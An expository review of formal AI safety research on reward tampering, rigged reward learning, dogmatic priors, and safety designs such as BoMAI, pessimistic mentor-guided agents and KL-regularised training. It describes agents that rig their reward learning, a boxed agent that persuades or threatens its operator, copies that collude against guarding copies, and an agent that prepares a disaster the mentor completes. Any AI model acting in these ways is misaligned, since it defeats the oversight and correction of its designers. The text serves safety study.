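Everitt and Hutter say that a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1 also pass the test in this example. Under their definition, both pass in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. In the lost position, the stuck sensor fails, and the swapped one passes only if the two utility functions are equally likely. In that case, the agent could learn the opposite of the truth without breaking the rule.

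The design is attractive because nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. The restricted agent could usually choose only states with working sensors. However, the theorem covers only a single action and reward, and the design needs beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensor works. The paper leaves open how to construct such beliefs in general.

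### Learning from what would have happened

The counterfactual function avoids the problem by scoring plans with data that the agent's plan can't affect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. If designers tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If they refer to what the envelope will say in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. They can instead refer to what the envelope would have said in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. Writing in the envelope is then useless to the agent, because it reveals nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have said.

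The proof of Theorem 29 relies on the fact that choosing a policy doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the environment it is in. Those beliefs determine what data the agent expects the default policy to have produced. Two policies that differ only in their actual data therefore have the same value. This holds even if the predictor isn't Bayesian.

But the agent needs a suitable default policy and must repeatedly simulate what that policy would have led to. According to the 2018 report, the agent can't ask for the particular information it needs and can learn it only if the default policy would have come across it. The report suggests a random or knowledge-seeking policy. But a random policy would sometimes take the self-reinforcing action a′, which would corrupt the hypothetical data too.

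### Rigging and influencing what one learns

Armstrong and colleagues ask more generally when an agent can steer what it learns. They describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h, and define two properties:

```
uninfluenceable:   P(R | h) = Σ over ν of  P(R | ν) · P(ν | h)
unriggable:        the expected R is the same for every policy
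```

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the environment ν determines the correct reward function, and the agent learns about it by learning which environment it is in. In an unriggable process, the agent's choice of policy can't change the average outcome of learning. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's expected posterior over environments equals its prior under any policy.

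In the paper's main example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child accepts the answer. A career as a banker brings a reward of 10, and one as a doctor brings 1.

| What the child believes | Property | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree |
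| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | Always decides the career |

In the middle row, "banker" has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, so the environment alone doesn't determine it.

Because of this gap between the two properties, an agent can manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule for goals, so that its goal is for its opponent to win, without changing which side it will play. It does so because losing is easier than winning. The chance of each goal is still one half, so the process is unriggable.

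Theorem 4 states that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers limited reassurance, because the counterpart has the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would still choose to lose. The counterpart can also require odd reward functions. In the child example, if both parents would say "banker", its reward function is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

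With a riggable process, an agent may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from becoming a doctor, even though asking her is worse by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never makes such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable (Proposition 6). If the process is riggable, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the agent does (Theorem 7).

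### A grid with two parents

The same paper tests these ideas in a small grid that contains the parents. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces its reward by 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each career a weight of one half. The standard agent follows the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so it treats what she would say as correct.

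| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
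| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows the mother's answer but has to visit her before the answer counts. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking because the answer would lower its expected reward. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the right object in both cases.

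The comparison depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy asked the father instead, the standard agent would make no mistakes when all four combinations are equally likely. Under the paper's method, the designers, rather than the agent, must choose which parent to believe.

Preventing rigging is also in tension with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. To prevent this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" or as a "parent".

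### The incentive to find out more

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process still has a reason to seek information. In the later version of their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter analyse agents that try to learn the intended reward function directly from data. Under assumptions similar to those for current-function agents, such an agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative.

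Learning about the reward function usually helps, but the agent may do so in harmful ways. In the pencil example, a fully reliable answer would raise the agent's expected reward from 0.8 to 1. The agent would give up any amount of reward below 0.2 to get that answer, and Everitt and Hutter warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

People can also improve the data deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes interfaces that change how people express their preferences, so that their choices fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. The interfaces are meant to leave people's underlying reward function unchanged. A rule against all influence over human data would forbid these interfaces too.

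Direct learning also depends heavily on what the designers assume about how people's statements relate to the true reward. The agent never observes that reward, so it can't learn the relation from experience. Designers commonly assume that people are roughly rational, but this assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. The agent may also mistake a genuine correction for uninformative data and ignore it. Designers don't have to specify the relation for a counterfactual agent if it can learn how people update the reward function and if people would update it in the same way under the default policy.

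### A feedback loop in language models

A recent experiment shows how a learner can distort its own reward without planning to. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly.

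The researchers first trained a model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you": good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1, used in place of human judges, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.12 per cent. A survey of human judges found a similar imbalance.

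When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, preferred the one without the keyword 79 per cent of the time. But the reward model had learned from the comparisons to reward the keyword, and scored the answer containing it higher in 77 per cent of such pairs. After further training, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4 to 100 per cent.

This resembles the self-reinforcing action in Example 33 more than the planned forgery in Example 32. The researchers created the link between quality and the keyword themselves, and nothing indicates that the model intended to influence its reward. When they removed the link, the bias did not grow. The judges also chose the better answers. The reward model went wrong because the comparisons did not show why the judges preferred those answers.

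Hahm and colleagues found similar growth in nine other biases, including brand promotion and statements about self-preservation, when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Existing remedies did not fully solve the problem without lowering answer quality.

### When the agent changes what people want

The theorems on conservation of belief assume that the agent's actions can't change the true reward function. If the agent can make its supervisor like paper clips, it can predict that the supervisor will probably want them tomorrow. This doesn't violate conservation of belief, because the supervisor's preferences will change along with the agent's belief about them.

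*Constructive Alignment* (2026) considers systems that shape people's preferences while estimating them. It proposes limits on a system's policies, including on how far they may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. The consistency condition in value reinforcement learning also restricts policies, but it concerns the agent's estimate of what a person wants. An agent could satisfy that condition and still change the person's preferences, so its designers have to decide whether the agent should serve the preferences people have now or the ones they will have later.

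## Failures of priors, exploration and model class

A Bayesian agent can fail even if the reward always equals what the designers intend and nothing can corrupt it, because the agent acts on its beliefs and may never take the action that would correct them.

Suppose a delivery robot takes the same slow route every day and earns 0.6 a step, while a faster route would earn 1. The robot gives weight w to the hypothesis that leaving its usual route even once brings a reward of 0 forever, and the remaining weight to the truth.

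```
value of keeping to the route   =  0.6
value of leaving it             =  w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1  =  1 − w
```

If w is above 0.4, the robot keeps to its route. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.6 per step there, so deliveries never change w, and the robot loses 0.4 per step permanently.

The earlier machine with the red lever posed the same dilemma. Whether caution makes sense depends on where the weight w comes from. In AIXI, it comes from the programming language used to measure how simple each environment is.

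### The dogmatic prior

The choice of programming language does little harm in pure prediction. A predictor that favours short programs makes only a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic computable sequence, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no similar guarantee against a bad choice of language.

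They start with any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small number ε above zero. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 and continues to do so forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell", and they build it into a new mixture:

```
ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ
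```

The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a legitimate belief for AIXI. Theorem 7 shows that as long as π's expected reward under ξ exceeds ε, π's action is the only optimal one under the new mixture.

The proof resembles the robot's calculation. While the agent follows π, the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. Hell keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and therefore:

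```
value of following π   >  ε
value of deviating     ≤  1/(1 + ε) × 0  +  ε/(1 + ε) × 1   <  ε
```

With ε = 0.01, the agent gives hell a weight of about 0.99. It would stick with a policy that earned 0.02 per step even in a world where it could earn 1. It considers other actions only when it expects almost no reward from following π.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy π that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3, even though random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at this task, because when π is about to get a bit wrong, the agent expects almost no reward from following it, so the prior doesn't stop it from deviating.

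The construction works for any Bayesian agent whose class includes such hells, if the prior can be arbitrary. Leike and Hutter mention an exception, in which every environment in the class is an ergodic Markov decision process and the agent looks further and further ahead. The agent can recover from any mistake in such environments, and its policy approaches the best one.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

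A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Theorem 18 of the 2015 paper proves that every other policy has it too, if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

To see why, suppose that policy B beats policy A in this sense. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever otherwise. A program for this environment has to store only one history and one action, so the environment is computable even if A is not. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption that B beats A. Even a policy that drives a robot off every cliff it meets is therefore Pareto optimal, because some computable environment gives maximum reward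 forever for doing so.

AIXI's other claim to optimality is that no agent earns more on average across all computable environments, but this holds only if the average uses the same weights as AIXI. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible average under the ordinary weights, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest if the weights are chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of programming language.

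### How much a natural prior would help

One defence is that nobody would choose such a language, and Leike and Hutter themselves say the dogmatic prior should count as unnatural. In an ordinary language, if π takes 100 bits to describe, a world that punishes every departure from π takes roughly 100 bits more to describe than the same world without the punishment. Its weight is therefore smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰, which makes it far too small to deter the agent.

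The defence is weaker for simple policies. "Always do nothing" takes only a few bits to describe, so the hell that enforces it starts with a noticeable weight. A balanced prior would give the same weight to a heaven in which the first departure brings a reward of 1 forever. If the agent considered only these two possibilities, it would expect 0.5 a step from departing, so it would abandon a habit that earned 0.4 a step, but the delivery robot would still keep to its route, which earns 0.6.

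It is also hard to say what makes a language natural. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, which failed because the stable set of weights he sought does not exist. Another idea is to accept only languages with short translations to and from a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference. This test would also admit some dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, translating ordinary programs into the dogmatic language takes only 7 extra bits. The reverse translation must include a description of π, which is short if π is simple.

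Even a mild prior can leave an agent stuck, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In their example, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the second action will never pay, and spreads the rest of its belief over possible starting steps, favouring early ones. With γ = 0.9:

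```
one try at the start:          0.25 × 1  +  0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5             ≈  0.59   >  0.5
another try, after a failure
at step 100:                   at most  1/103 × 1  +  102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5  ≈  0.46   <  0.5
```

The agent explores at first, but if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, trying again is no longer worthwhile. If the action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent never discovers the change.

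### The price of trying everything

Designers could make the agent explore more than its beliefs justify. Tor Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp agent explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. Another agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks a candidate environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then picks again.

Both agents are weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment, the average gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to shrink to zero. AIXI has neither property.

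Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment without a "heaven", then with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose a robot keeps passing an unmarked button and has pressed it exactly ten times. Some computable environment matches the robot's world up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh press. If the robot never pressed the button again, it would keep missing that reward and so would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. Asymptotic optimality has to hold in every computable environment, so the robot can never stop pressing the button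 for good. The same argument applies to any computable sequence of actions that the robot has endless opportunities to carry out.

If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, the robot has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

The result depends on these conditions:

- The agent's guarantee covers all computable environments. A designer who could rule out heavens behind unmarked buttons would not need such a broad guarantee.
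- The true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, which means that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum. In a heaven, the agent could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents explore this much even if there is a heaven.
- Destruction remains accessible, meaning that the agent repeatedly finds itself in a recognisable situation where some computable course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying it. Otherwise the agent counts as incapacitated.

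Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. It requires these dangerous situations to make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

"Incapacitated" is an interpretation of the mathematics. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its capacity if it can no longer destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person that ability. But an agent that had somehow made its surroundings completely safe would also meet the formal condition. The theorem also doesn't limit how long this takes, so the agent might do useful work for a long time first.

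The theorem applies to any event, including events that harm people. For example, either the robot burns down the house or it loses every recognisable chance to do so.

The guarantee may not even be worth having. An agent in a trap counts as optimal once it does the best it can there, even if that yields almost no reward. Leike and Hutter had already pointed out that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by entering a trap, and that BayesExp must take actions it knows are likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

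Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high. Similarly, one of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right never to test the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Safer designs leave exploration to a mentor or assume the worst about unfamiliar actions.

### Missing probability as death

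Programs in AIXI's class that stop producing percepts also cause problems. If programs with half of the weight predict percept A next, programs with 30 per cent predict percept B, and the rest run forever without printing anything, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy chooses actions only after a history that ends in a percept. Theorem 5 shows that missing probability affects a policy's value exactly as if the agent might enter a state where the reward is 0 forever. This zero arises because the sum of rewards has no further terms, so the designers don't have to program it.

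Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can, because the constant doesn't affect the implicit reward for death. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and the agent has some action with a positive value, it avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can (Theorem 8). For example, designers who score good work at −0.1 and bad work at −0.9 have ranked the two correctly, but their agent will still choose certain death over good work.

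Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward range to control an agent's drive to preserve itself, perhaps as a tripwire that makes the agent shut itself down before it becomes dangerously intelligent. But "death" here means only that the agent's percepts stop, and nothing in the theorems gives the agent a reason to avoid harming others before that happens.

An agent that doesn't know its environment becomes overconfident about its safety as it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one includes a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 steps, the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of only 11 per cent, even if it is true. The only evidence for the dangerous hypothesis would be the agent's own death, which it can't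 learn from.

Under mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the real danger (Theorem 11). Martin and colleagues distinguish this from learning that it is immortal, since AIXI may still expect other actions to kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter argue that a program that stops producing output has only failed to make a prediction. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. On their reading, 0.5 and 0.3 are minimum probabilities for A and B, and the agent does not know how to divide the remaining 0.2, so it has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one.

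The agent can choose actions by judging each policy under the distribution where that policy does worst. The Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary average, calculates this worst-case value. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case after a program stops producing output is a reward of 0 forever, so the agent behaves as it would under the death reading (Theorem 11). Otherwise, the two readings can lead to different choices.

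Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first pays 1. The second pays 2, but each use has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Under the death reading:

```
always the first action    =  1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …)                      =  1
always the second action   =  2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …)    =  2/3
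```

Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow silence is the lowest possible reward, which is 1 a step. The second action is then worth 4/3. The following table shows what happens when the designers add the same constant to both rewards:

| Constant added | Always the first action | Always the second, as death | Always the second, as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
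| +3 | 4 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

Under the death reading, the agent prefers the first action in the top two rows and the second action in the last row. Under the ignorance reading, it prefers the second action in every row, because the constant shifts every value, including the worst case, by the same amount.

This consistency is an advantage only if silence does not mean death. If the second action can wreck the machine, the agent that treats silence as ignorance takes that risk in all three rows. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An alternative is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the other probabilities, which would turn 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. However, they see no standard way to do this that is clearly right.

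### A world that contains the agent

The convergence theorem assumes that the true environment is in the agent's model class. AIXI is incomputable, so it lies outside its own model class, and a world in which something else predicts or copies AIXI may lie outside it too. When two AIXIs share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so neither is guaranteed to predict even its own rewards.

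A direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this variant joint AIXI. The agent's actions then become evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. One predicts that the agent will go left with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. If the agent goes left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9 before any percept arrives. The do-operator would prevent this update because it treats an action as an intervention.

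Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter test it in perhaps the simplest environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never converges to this rule. The total probability it assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

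Surprisingly, rescaling the probabilities to sum to one fixes much of the problem. The predictor then learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes (Theorem 11 of that paper). It is an open problem whether a similar result holds for random environments.

The proof of this failure also assumes a worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and the harmful action sequence must be incomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

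Another fix is to enlarge the model class until it includes the agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It may answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An AIXI agent that uses the oracle belongs to its own model class. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about a self-improving system.

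*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents consider possible universes, each including the agent and everything around it. The paper proves that the agents' class of universes contains the true one, a condition called a grain of truth. Their predictions then converge to the truth, even when several such agents are predicting one another.

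These agents also make different choices from ordinary ones, because they treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, so an agent that considers only the effects of its action defects. Now let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice:

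```
value of cooperating   =  3q
value of defecting     =  1·q + 5·(1 − q)  =  5 − 4q
```

The embedded agent cooperates if q is above 5/7 (about 0.71), and two copies of the same program would make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents, because such universes take fewer bits to describe.

They present this cooperation as a benefit, and it would be one in many negotiations. It could be a disadvantage if designers used copies of an agent to guard one another. Cohen's argument about guards assumed that the agent would have to make them a credible offer, but copies that reason this way might cooperate against their designers without any offer.

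A grain of truth does not remove the problem of untried actions either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent does what it believes is best. Its beliefs can still be wrong about actions it never takes, so an embedded delivery robot could also keep to its slow route forever.

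## Agent designs with safety guarantees and what they assume

Cohen, Hutter and others have designed agents that leave risky exploration to a mentor, which is a human or trusted policy that sometimes chooses the agent's actions. The aim is to avoid both the delivery robot's excessive caution and the dangers of trying everything. These agents still learn by Bayes' rule over a very broad class of environments, but each design drops some other premise of the argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward.

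### An agent in a sealed room

Seizing control of reward pays off only if the agent has a long future in which to collect it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, removed that future. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent's actions are text on a screen, and the operator types in observations and rewards. Each episode goes as follows:

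1. The operator starts the episode and the door locks.
2. The agent estimates how much it would learn if the mentor acted for the whole episode. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor do so.
3. Otherwise, the agent picks the environment it considers most probable and maximises the reward it expects there, for this episode only.
4. If the operator presses the button to leave, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.

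The agent's rewards for the episode are final before its words can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase them. But the agent also has to believe this. It might suspect that its reward is the number a certain memory cell eventually holds, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so which one the agent favors depends on its prior.

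BoMAI's prior penalises memory used during an episode. Each candidate environment has a fixed number of memory cells for calculations during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Each cell multiplies the environment's weight by a constant c below 1. If the outside world can't affect the current episode, a model can do all its calculations about the outside world between episodes. A model in which outside tampering changes the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more cells. With c = 0.01, five extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 10 billion.

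A model is "benign" if an episode's rewards never depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Theorem 5 shows that as c approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

- The most probable model eventually predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour accurately.
- By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
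- If c is small enough, the most probable model eventually needs no more memory than the true one.

This is what "asymptotically unambitious" means. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and until the agent's model is accurate, the proof does not rule out a small, wrong model in which gaining outside power leads to more reward. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it can make elaborate plans about a world it never sees. They admit that this part is hand-waving.

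The assumption about memory is also open to doubt. A model counts as accurate if it is right about what the agent actually does, so it could misrepresent parts of the room that the agent never tests and use the memory it saves to model the outside world. The paper's evidence is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory, which falls well short of establishing the assumption.

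BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as its mentor would (Theorem 4), if the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those it considers. The mentor also takes control less and less often, because the squared exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. For example, an exploration probability of 1/i^0.6 in episode i would meet this condition, and the mentor would run about 600 of the first million episodes.

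The main drawback is that the operator has to judge the work before leaving the room, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the agent's last proposal. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets high reward. The operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving, but would have to recognise that the agent's instructions are dangerous.

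### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that needs no sealed room. It drops the premise that the agent maximises expected reward. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks environments by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β.
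2. It finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of these environments. That value is its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what such a mentor would earn there.
4. It lets the mentor act if that figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

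Suppose the delivery robot considers three environments:

| Environment | Weight | Value of usual route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the robot keeps A and B, so the shortcut is worth at least 0.8 and beats the usual route. With β = 0.97, it must also keep C, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0. The robot then prefers the usual route, even though the shortcut's expected value is about 0.86.

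The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is its prior weight, Theorem 11 gives this bound:

```
P(the agent's own policy is never the first to cause E)  ≥  1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)
```

If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999.

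The proof uses the same kind of "hell" that Leike and Hutter used to paralyse AIXI. As in their proof, the weights of μ_E and the true environment keep the same ratio until E happens. For any c above 1, the chance that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, so μ_E probably stays among the environments the agent keeps. Any policy about to cause E then has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent either finds a better policy or calls the mentor.

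The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but some program must be able to recognise E from the history within the computing limits that define the agent's class of environments. The true environment must belong to that class, and real rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. The agent must also believe that the mentor's actual policy is possible.

The guarantee covers only who takes the last step. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time (Theorem 15). Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices are biased. E would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with this agent. If β is close to 1, Theorem 11 implies that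 the mentor probably makes the choice that makes E happen. In a more dangerous setting, the agent could prepare a disaster that an ordinary action by the mentor completes.

The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it calls the mentor tends to zero. The paper gives no rate for either. The agent also avoids good events that have never happened, because it can't distinguish them from bad ones.

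### Staying close to an imitator of people

Developers of language models already use another form of restraint. When they train a model further with rewards, they penalise it for departing from the original model (the base policy), which predicts human text. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how strongly an observer should expect the new policy's actions to distinguish it from the base policy:

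```
KL(new ‖ base)  =  Σ over actions a of  new(a) · log( new(a) / base(a) )
```

If the new policy always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 100, its KL divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is infinite if the new policy has any chance of taking an action that the base policy never takes. If the base policy were a group of trusted people, any finite limit on the divergence would therefore forbid everything that those people would never do.

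But the base policy is only an imitation. If people would never press a certain button and the imitator gives it a 1 per cent chance, pressing it costs the agent just 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap can be disastrous when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time, and v is any target below the best value the agent could achieve. Then some policy π exceeds v at a cost of less than:

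```
KL(π ‖ imitator)  <  d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))    bits
```

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, U is the agent's utility function, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, h, and d is a small constant. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so K(U) is small.

In the proof, every model of the people has a variant that behaves the same until E, then switches to pursuing reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the variants keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's belief, because evidence from before E can't distinguish them from the originals. After E, the agent can follow the variants' policy while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues. With Δ = 30, that limit is about 21 nats.

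More training data barely helps, because the formula doesn't include the amount of data. As data accumulates, simple events stop being unprecedented, and this can only help by making the next unprecedented event take longer to describe. Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that no one has recorded. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another standard measure, would be worse. Even if the imitation of people were perfect, the agent would increase the probability only of reward-maximising actions (Theorem 2).

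The theorem shows that there is a policy that earns high reward and incurs little penalty. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on a separate argument that near-maximal reward requires seizing control of the reward.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

The same paper includes an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text). The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

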